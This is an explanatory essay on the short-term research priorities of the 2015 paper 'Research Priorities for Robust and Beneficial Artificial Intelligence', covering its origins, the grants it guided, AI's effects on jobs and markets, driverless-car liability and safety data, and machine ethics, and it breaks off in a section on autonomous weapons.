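# The Short-Term Research Priorities in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015)

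## The paper, its authors and the grants it guided

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, is a ten-page article in *AI Magazine*, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It lists questions that the authors wanted researchers to take up so that AI would be beneficial, meaning good for society, and robust, meaning dependable enough to guarantee those benefits. The authors offer the questions as examples, not a complete list. Half of the article concerns the short term, meaning AI systems in use or in prospect in 2015, and the rest concerns systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

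Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Dewey was then a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

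### The conference and the open letter

The article grew out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and ethicists, kept the press out, and promised that nobody would share a talk without the speaker's permission. Russell, Tegmark and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind sat on the scientific committee.

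Parts of the programme went into the article almost unchanged. The first heading came from a session called "Optimizing the economic impact of AI", and the second from a session on law and ethics. The programme also joked that carmakers who halved the 32,000 annual US traffic deaths would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The article repeats the joke with 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits. The two remaining sessions dealt with human-level AI and with an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines. No session was devoted to verification or computer security, so the computer science heading, the longest in the short-term half, seems to owe less to the programme than the other two.

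An open letter followed within days. It had over 70 signatories by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The full text, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to an attached priorities document for examples. The signatories included the leading machine learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

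The reported number of signatures on the open letter (2015) has grown over time. The editors of *AI Magazine*, who printed the letter in the same issue as the article, put it at nearly 7,000, as does the article itself. In the preprint version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave over 8,000, and by September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was showing 11,251. Russell and colleagues describe the signatories as supporting the priorities outlined in the article, which is a generous reading. The signatories endorsed a statement that research on robust and beneficial AI is important and timely and that concrete directions for it exist, which someone could sign while thinking half the listed priorities misguided.

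### What is on the list

The short-term priorities fall under three headings:

- **Optimizing AI's economic impact:** forecasts of which jobs will be automated and when, disruption of other markets, policies for managing adverse effects, and better economic measures.
- **Law and ethics research:** liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and how to choose between policies.
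- **Computer science research for robust AI:** verification, validity, security and control.

The four terms under the last heading correspond to four ways a system can fail, and the authors pose a question for each except security. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties. Control means enabling meaningful human control after the system has begun to operate ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

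A self-driving car can show how verification, validity, security and control differ. If its software breaks the written rule for braking, verification has failed. If the software follows the rule but the rule doesn't account for cyclists, validity has failed. If a stranger takes over the brakes by radio, security has failed, and if the driver sees the danger but cannot take the wheel, control has failed. The distinction matters because a proof that the software obeys the braking rule does not protect the cyclist. The authors develop this point by splitting a verification theorem into assumptions about the environment and requirements on behaviour.

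### Where the short term ends

Russell and colleagues distinguish short-term from long-term research by the capability of the systems involved. Long-term research is about systems that learn from experience with humanlike breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They give no date for the arrival of such systems. They justify the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense if the chance of a fire is non-negligible, even if it isn't high. They also present this work as an addition to the short-term research, which they think is worth doing whatever happens later.

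The paper's division between short-term and long-term research is loose. All four robustness headings return in the long-term half with harder cases. Verification has to cover systems that modify themselves, and validity has to cope with human values that nobody can write down in full. Security includes containing the AI system itself, and control includes systems that have reason to resist being shut down. The economic and legal headings have no long-term counterpart. The long-term half also wrongly refers back to strong guarantees for machine learning as a topic of short-term validity, when the short-term half discusses them under verification.

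Later writers have questioned the distinction between short-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that people who use the two labels conflate four separate things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI systems are (capabilities), how far ahead their effects lie (impacts), how well anyone understands the issue (certainty) and how much is at stake (extremity). They take their examples from other authors, but the 2015 list also illustrates their point. One of its short-term economic questions is what allows a population to flourish when its members need not work, with the aristocrats of antiquity and present-day citizens of Qatar as cases. That question concerns a far-reaching social change, and the short-term label does not specify how capable the machines would have to be to bring it about. The list also includes the question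 of whether autonomous weapons might start wars by accident, which is short-term in capabilities but extreme in its stakes.

Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a 2016 dispute. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon to counter the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that such AI could threaten human existence. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Etzioni and Bostrom had both signed the open letter, which suggests that it drew support from people with quite different views of the risk.

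The article's topic headings have remained more useful than its division into short-term and long-term priorities. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) matched their own research directions to the article, placing formal verification of machine learning systems under "Verification" and preference learning, in which a system infers what people want, under "Validity". Russell and colleagues had discussed inferring preferences only in their long-term half, but Critch and Krueger used the heading without regard to that division.

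### From draft to print

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark last updated their draft of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* on 23 January 2015. It has the same structure as the published article and most of the same sentences. The cuts were mainly technical suggestions. The draft proposed extending work on Bayesian quadrature, a way of estimating integrals that also tracks the uncertainty of the estimate, to make stronger statements about how learning algorithms perform. It also named three techniques for machine ethics: semantic networks for reasoning from past cases, hierarchical constraint satisfaction, and weighted prospective abduction. The published article leaves out all of these. Little was lost, since the draft gave each technique no more than a phrase, but the short-term half now offers computer scientists fewer specific places to start.

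The additions mostly concern society. The authors kept the draft's question about what policies were worth studying and added one about how they might be enacted. They also added a question about weapons in the hands of oppressors or terrorists, and reworded the one about who bears responsibility for an autonomous weapon.

Russell and colleagues also rewrote the conclusion to answer unnamed critics who had called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" the description. They reply that growing capabilities plainly increase AI's potential impact on society, that AI researchers have a duty to make the impact beneficial, and that they believe this can be done. They defend their motives but do not address the more practical worry that talk of danger might lead to bad regulation. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, considered that worry when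 it decided to support such research in 2015. It saw some risk that any work in the field would attract counterproductive regulation, but expected its grant on balance to make such regulation less likely.

### The agenda as a call for proposals

Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference. On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015) announced that he had given $10 million for a research programme on safe and beneficial AI, which the Future of Life Institute would run. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important.

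The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million of this money and took its topics nearly word for word from the priorities document. It repeats the definitions of the four robustness terms but omits the question that accompanies control. It also repeats the problem of how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost, as well as the list of criteria for judging a policy. The closing words of the security definition appear at the end of that list, apparently through a copying error.

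However, the institute chose the weights itself, and expected to spend very roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education. Policy takes up one paragraph of the article, at the end of the law and ethics heading, and education is not among the article's priorities. Economics has its own heading in the article but shared the 15% with law and ethics.

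A rule about which projects got priority changed the agenda more than the percentages did. Any project that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, but priority went to research that would still help if AI greatly exceeded its current capabilities. Near-term projects met that test only if their results were likely to be important first steps towards long-term solutions, whereas in the article the short-term questions are worth answering for their own sake. Applicants evidently noticed the rule. In the summaries that accompany the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Peter Asaro describes his project on legal liability as concerning systems that "supersede current capabilities", a phrase from the call. The rule also carried some scientific risk because, as Critch and Krueger point out, a safety technique that works on present systems but fails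 on more powerful ones can create a false sense of security.

The Future of Life Institute's call for grant proposals was blunter about what might go wrong than the article was. The institute told applicants that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Critch and Krueger found no direct discussion of existential risk in the article, although it does quote a Stanford document on superintelligences that would threaten humanity.

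### What the money bought

Kumar reports that nearly 300 applicants competed and that the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winning projects and about $7 million in awards on 1 July 2015. The institute's later page on the completed programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

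Several awards match the short-term list closely. Alex Aiken proposed to build software with formal proofs that its probabilistic inferences are correct, Heather Roff to study meaningful human control of weapons, and Michael Webb to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. The largest sum in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a strategic research centre at Oxford. This was a little over a fifth of the total, about the share the institute had planned for all policy work. The four conference and education grants add up to $448,807, or between 6% and 7% of the total, well short of the expected 15%.

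About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published a review that cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and of 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These figures measure activity and are weak evidence of how many of the agenda's questions had been answered. The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising enough that they might have funded them directly. They would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects, some of which they thought would have gone ahead anyway. They had also grown more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done regardless.

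The clearest sign of wider influence is that a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell argued for including language like that of the institute's call for proposals in one of the foundation's calls. Open Philanthropy could not say whether the contact had anything to do with the grants. The institute, however, had told applicants that a good candidate for its funding would generally be a poor candidate for the foundation's.

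Dewey, who supplied many of the review's judgements, had helped to run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy's staff. The institute's staff read the review before publication, and Russell led one of the winning projects. The review covers weaknesses openly enough to be useful, but its favourable judgements come largely from people who helped to produce the results.

Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. It suspected that small budgets and a laborious application had led some strong teams to withdraw. The article's short-term half also gives little attention to neural networks, mentioning them once, in a sentence on verification, though today's leading AI systems are built on them. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) awarded a second round of grants from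 Musk's pledge, it narrowed the subject to safety and strategy for artificial general intelligence, AI with humanlike breadth. Most of the short-term questions about jobs, liability and privacy would have been hard to fit within that subject.

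## Jobs, income and economic policy

In the 2015 article, Russell and colleagues ask how to get the most economic benefit from AI while limiting harms such as inequality and unemployment. They note the argument that AI could greatly increase humanity's total wealth. They add that automation may also push incomes further towards a power law, a distribution in which a very small group receives much of the total, and that the gap may follow lines of race, class and gender.

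### Forecasting which jobs computers could do

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Frey and Osborne, on when and in what order jobs would become automated. Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine learning researchers, they went through the tasks of the 70 occupations they felt surest about, and labelled an occupation 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took nine O\*NET ratings of things computers were bad at. Three covered perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two covered creativity (originality and fine arts), and four covered social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion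 and caring for others).

Frey and Osborne used a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, to model how the nine ratings related to the labels. It gave each of 702 occupations a score *f*, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converted into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. Those between 0.3 and 0.7 made up another 19%, and those below 0.3 made up 33%.

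To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labels and had it predict the rest. It scored 0.894, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the classifier was being tested against Frey and Osborne's own judgements.

The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of employment in occupations that could technically be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". People have often wrongly quoted it as a forecast of job losses. Whether employers will automate a job also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and public acceptance, all of which Frey and Osborne left out. Job losses then depend on other factors, such as whether lower prices bring in more customers.

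Frey and Osborne also acknowledged that scoring whole occupations hides the variation within them. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made this their main objection in 2016, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. People with the same job title do different work, and many of them have some tasks that are hard to automate. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

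The two counts can give different results. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers, and software can enter and reconcile data but can't deal with clients. Fifteen of the bookkeepers spend 90% of their time on work the software can do, and the other 85 spend half their time on it. If the occupation as a whole scores 0.8, the occupation-level count classifies all 100 jobs as at risk, while a task-level count that requires at least 70% of a job to be automatable classifies 15 that way.

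The lower number may not be the better guide to job losses. The software could do the work of 56 full-time bookkeepers (15 × 0.9 + 85 × 0.5), so employers could get the same output from 44 people by sharing out the remaining tasks. But if cheaper bookkeeping led clients to buy about 2.3 times as much of it, all 100 would still have work.

### What the employment data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much a language model could help with or take over their tasks.

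Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is how far young people's employment in the exposed jobs is below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

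The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. That pattern is the best evidence in the payroll data that AI is part of the cause, since a cause such as higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken the case. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers controlled for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. But the control may hide some of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 they were roughly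 back to their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later fall isn't just the end of the boom.

More seriously, the gap is much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, it is 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and 13.2 points in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and differ most on education, health and public administration. Applying the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs therefore probably overstates the effect.

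The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks at the whole labour market instead. Brookings researchers worked with the lab to measure how much the share of workers in each occupation had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and found that the labour market had been mostly stable. A later report from the lab, quoted by Fortune (2026), reached the same conclusion. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

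The Yale and ADP results can be reconciled. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers equals less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample. A change that small could easily go undetected in a measure of the whole economy and still matter a great deal to people looking for a first job.

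Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in outcomes for adopters and non-adopters over the same period. They found no effect on earnings or hours for workers or workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after the chatbots arrived. The result also held for early-career jobs.

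The Danish finding is harder to reconcile with the ADP one. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the American gap was still widening well after those two years. The Danish study's comparison of adopters with non-adopters may explain more. If every firm in an occupation cuts junior hiring, including firms that only expect to use AI, hiring falls in both groups and the comparison finds no effect. The ADP design has the opposite weakness, because it attributes any other harm to the same occupations to AI exposure. Danish labour institutions may also matter, though neither study tests this.

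The Danish records do show that work changed. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard describe new tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into other systems. Chatbot users also tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few moved to change average earnings.

Other American studies from late 2026 differ mainly on whether young people are ending up unemployed. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking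 for one.

Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of US unemployment figures. Brookings points out in a review that the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which limits what it can show about narrow age groups within exposed occupations. A weak job market can also have effects other than unemployment. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that among graduates of the most AI-exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This would also explain how Brynjolfsson and colleagues could find little change in base pay, since pay within a given job can hold steady while new graduates end up in lower-paying jobs.

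Frey and Osborne's forecast of "a decade or two" runs until 2033, so it's too early to judge their total, but their ranking of occupations already looks wrong in places. They expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill work, and gave application developers a probability of just 0.042. Young people's employment has since fallen in occupations including software development and customer service, which had a middling probability of 0.55. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute's longer companion document, includes the question of how far ahead anyone could predict that an industry would be largely automated, with 20 years, 10 years, six months and "Not at all?" as possible answers. Frey and Osborne's forecast for software was badly off even though they made it less than ten years before ChatGPT.

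### Disruption in other markets

Russell and colleagues write that AI could disrupt finance, insurance, actuarial work and many consumer markets by predicting what people and markets will do. They suggest identifying vulnerable markets by looking for ones that are highly complex and offer large rewards for handling that complexity.

Mortgage lending fits the description, since a lender that predicts defaults better than its rivals can offer safer borrowers a lower rate and leave them the riskier ones. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther used US mortgage records to predict defaults with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, then modelled the interest rates that would follow. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and rates became more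 unequal both between and within groups. Most of this came from the new models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, not from inferring a borrower's race.

The rates came from a model of the market, not from lenders' actual offers. The study still shows how a more accurate prediction can produce the kind of disparity expected from automation in the 2015 article. Policymakers who looked only at employment would miss this disparity.

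### Replacing income and replacing work

Russell and colleagues list several policies for managing the adverse effects: educational reform, apprenticeships, labour-intensive infrastructure projects, and changes to the minimum wage, taxes and the social safety net. They also call for research on a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. But they separate the loss of income from the other harms of being out of work, which a payment might not address. "Unemployment is not the same as leisure," they write, and they link it to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation.

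These other harms may depend on culture. The institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* cites research linking long working hours to higher perceived status in the United States and lower perceived status in Europe. One of its research questions is whether such differences could predict how well a society would cope with low employment.

The best American evidence on unconditional payments comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois by OpenResearch. The non-profit gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payment reduced labour market participation by about 2 percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Sarah Miller and colleagues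 found that the money eased stress at first but did not improve mental health after the first year.

The trial is good evidence that $1,000 a month doesn't make most people stop working, but much weaker evidence about an economy with little work in it. The recipients could still take jobs, most people around them worked, and they knew the payments would end. Nobody had to raise taxes to fund the programme, and it was too small to change what local employers paid. It also tested extra money for people who mostly kept their jobs. The harder question is what happens to people who lose their jobs and receive money instead.

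The recent employment data suggest a more immediate policy problem. If AI mostly reduces hiring, unemployment insurance will miss many of the people affected, because it generally requires past earnings. Apprenticeships and subsidies for a first job would target them better. These were a small item on the 2015 list, but the case for them now looks stronger than the case for a basic income, at least while total employment is growing.

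### Measuring an economy with free goods

Real GDP per capita, an economy's output per person adjusted for inflation, may not capture the benefits and harms of a heavily automated economy, and Russell and colleagues ask for better measures. GDP values goods at the price people pay, so it can fall when a free product replaces a paid one, even if more people benefit. Suppose a million households each spend $50 a year on an encyclopedia, which adds $50 million to GDP. If a free website replaces it and ten million households use the site, GDP falls by that $50 million, minus whatever the site earns and the households now spend on other things.

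One alternative to GDP is GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Erwin Diewert and others proposed it in 2019 in *GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods in the Digital Economy*. They offered people money to give up a free service for a period, and made some of the offers real so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The amount people demand is an estimate of what the service is worth to them. By this method, counting Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth.

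GDP-B is a sensible correction for free goods, and economists could apply it to a free chatbot in the same way. It is less useful for measuring harms. A person may demand a high price to leave a social network only because all their friends are on it, and still wish that it didn't exist. GDP-B is also a total, so it could rise quickly while new graduates' earnings fell.

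## Liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and ethics

Russell and colleagues open their law and ethics questions with a joke that if carmakers halved 40,000 road deaths, they would get 20,000 lawsuits. The joke reflects a real problem, because the families of the 20,000 people who still died would know whom to sue, while the 20,000 people saved would never know they had been. Carmakers would also have to pay for crashes that human drivers and their insurers pay for now.

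### When safer cars cost their makers more

Suppose crashes cost a total of C a year and carmakers pay a share s of it, or sC. If driverless cars cut the total by a fraction r but their makers pay everything that remains, the makers' bill becomes (1 − r)C, which is higher than before whenever s is below 1 − r. In the joke, r is 0.5, so the bill rises unless carmakers already pay at least half the cost of all crashes. If they pay 2%, to take an illustrative figure, their bill rises 25-fold, from 0.02C to 0.5C, even though the total cost of crashes has halved.

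The best current figures for r come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. If r is 0.95, the threshold for s drops to 5%, and the makers in the example pay 2.5 times as much as before instead of 25 times. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, which puts the threshold at 18%.

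These figures measure injuries, whereas the joke is about deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not report them separately because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

The simple model overstates the problem for makers in two ways. Human drivers who run into a driverless car remain liable for it, so its maker won't pay for every crash. Makers can also raise their prices, because buyers no longer need to insure themselves as drivers. Everyone else saves (1 − s)C, which is rC more than the makers' extra cost. Makers can't recover all of this saving through prices, because part of it goes to pedestrians and other road users, who don't buy the car.

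### How good the safety evidence is

The peer-reviewed basis for Waymo's figures is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by company researchers Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues. It compares 11 types of crash, using 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from reports that federal regulators require, and calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), the largest reduction in number for any crash type. No type was significantly more common for Waymo.

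Quartz lists the critics' main reservations: the cars drive only on pre-mapped city roads, severe crashes are rare, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The comparison also excludes freeways, covers no city with much snow and doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

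More independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Companies have had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Counting only those, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The difference for all reportable crashes varied much more by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

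The close agreement on injuries makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's results as company publicity. However, IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and other companies publish little or none. The evidence supports conclusions about Waymo on the streets where it operates, but almost none about its competitors.

### When a person shares the driving

A driver using driver assistance is still responsible for watching the road, so after a crash a court has to divide the blame. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

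In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the award against Tesla at $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

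Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July, lists the case as pending. That day, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to the $42.6 million in compensation, Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total.

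Punitive damages make up over 80% of the award, and the formula for s and r has no term for them. A maker can plan for a predictable cost per crash much more easily than for a small chance of a $200 million penalty.

### Three legal frameworks

The United States has no federal liability law for driverless cars, so injured people sue mainly under state law. Federal regulators, who oversee the vehicles themselves, are working on tests of how driverless cars behave on the road and hope to finalise them before President Trump's term ends. In June 2026 they proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive.

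Under a 2018 British law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable to the regulator for how the car drives. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

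The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, which is hard with a machine learning system. A court may therefore presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

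The British scheme looks best for victims, who don't have to wait for the insurer and the maker to settle their dispute. The European rules make it easier to win a claim against a maker but don't make makers pay for every crash. All three systems adapt road traffic law or product law rather than treating driverless cars as a matter for "cyberlaw", the body of internet and software law that the 2015 article suggested as one option.

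The article also mentions a proposal by the law professor Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission, a small body of experts to advise agencies, courts and lawmakers. Calo pointed out in 2014 that US transport officials had needed help from NASA engineers to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Congress has not created the commission, and expertise remains spread across agencies that deal separately with cars, drones and medical devices. The commission could have worked on the crash-reporting system, which IIHS considers inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

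### Putting a price on injury

The article's machine ethics problem is how to weigh a small risk of injury against a near-certain material loss. The standard economic answer is to compare expected costs.

Suppose a sofa falls off a truck in front of a driverless car. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 95% chance of hitting the sofa and suffering $40,000 of damage, an expected cost of $38,000. If it swerves into the cycle lane, it avoids the sofa but has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for cost-benefit analysis valued preventing a death at $13.2 million in 2023 and preventing a serious injury at 10.5% of that, or about $1.39 million. The expected cost of swerving is therefore about $13,900, less than that of braking, so the car should swerve.

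The answer changes if the chance of injury is above 2.7%. A car that underestimates the risk to the cyclist by a factor of three will make the wrong choice even by its own standard.

Many people would object to the calculation itself. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue that pricing lives and health hides questions of fairness, including who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Here the car's owner saves $38,000 on average, while the cyclist bears the risk without having agreed to it. The official values come largely from what people accept in return for small risks to themselves, such as higher pay for dangerous work, so they don't establish a right to impose risks on others.

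Russell and colleagues also ask whether national standards should cover such trade-offs. Germany has such a standard in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh people by personal characteristics. This would rule out sacrificing a person to save a car, but it doesn't settle the case of the sofa. All driving carries some risk of injury, so a car allowed no risk would never move. Engineers have to set a limit, and any limit implies a price for risk. They could reasonably set a higher price for risks to people outside the car, who don't benefit from the trip.

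The article also cites *Moral Machines* (2008), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that the amount of computation an ethical theory requires matters when choosing one for a machine. If ten road users are nearby and each could react in three ways, a car comparing every outcome would have to consider 59,049 combinations for each manoeuvre. At 30 mph, it travels 1.3 metres every tenth of a second. Designers may therefore need a rule that requires less computation, such as braking in the lane unless the next lane is clear. In the example, that rule would spare the cyclist and cost the owner $38,000. It is also simple enough for the public to debate.

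### Autonomous weapons

Russell and colleagues ask how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons, and governments still haven't agreed on an answer. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offer an influential proposal in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Under their proposal, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and commanders must have trained its operators. By this standard, an operator who approves every target on a screen without time to check it doesn't have meaningful control.

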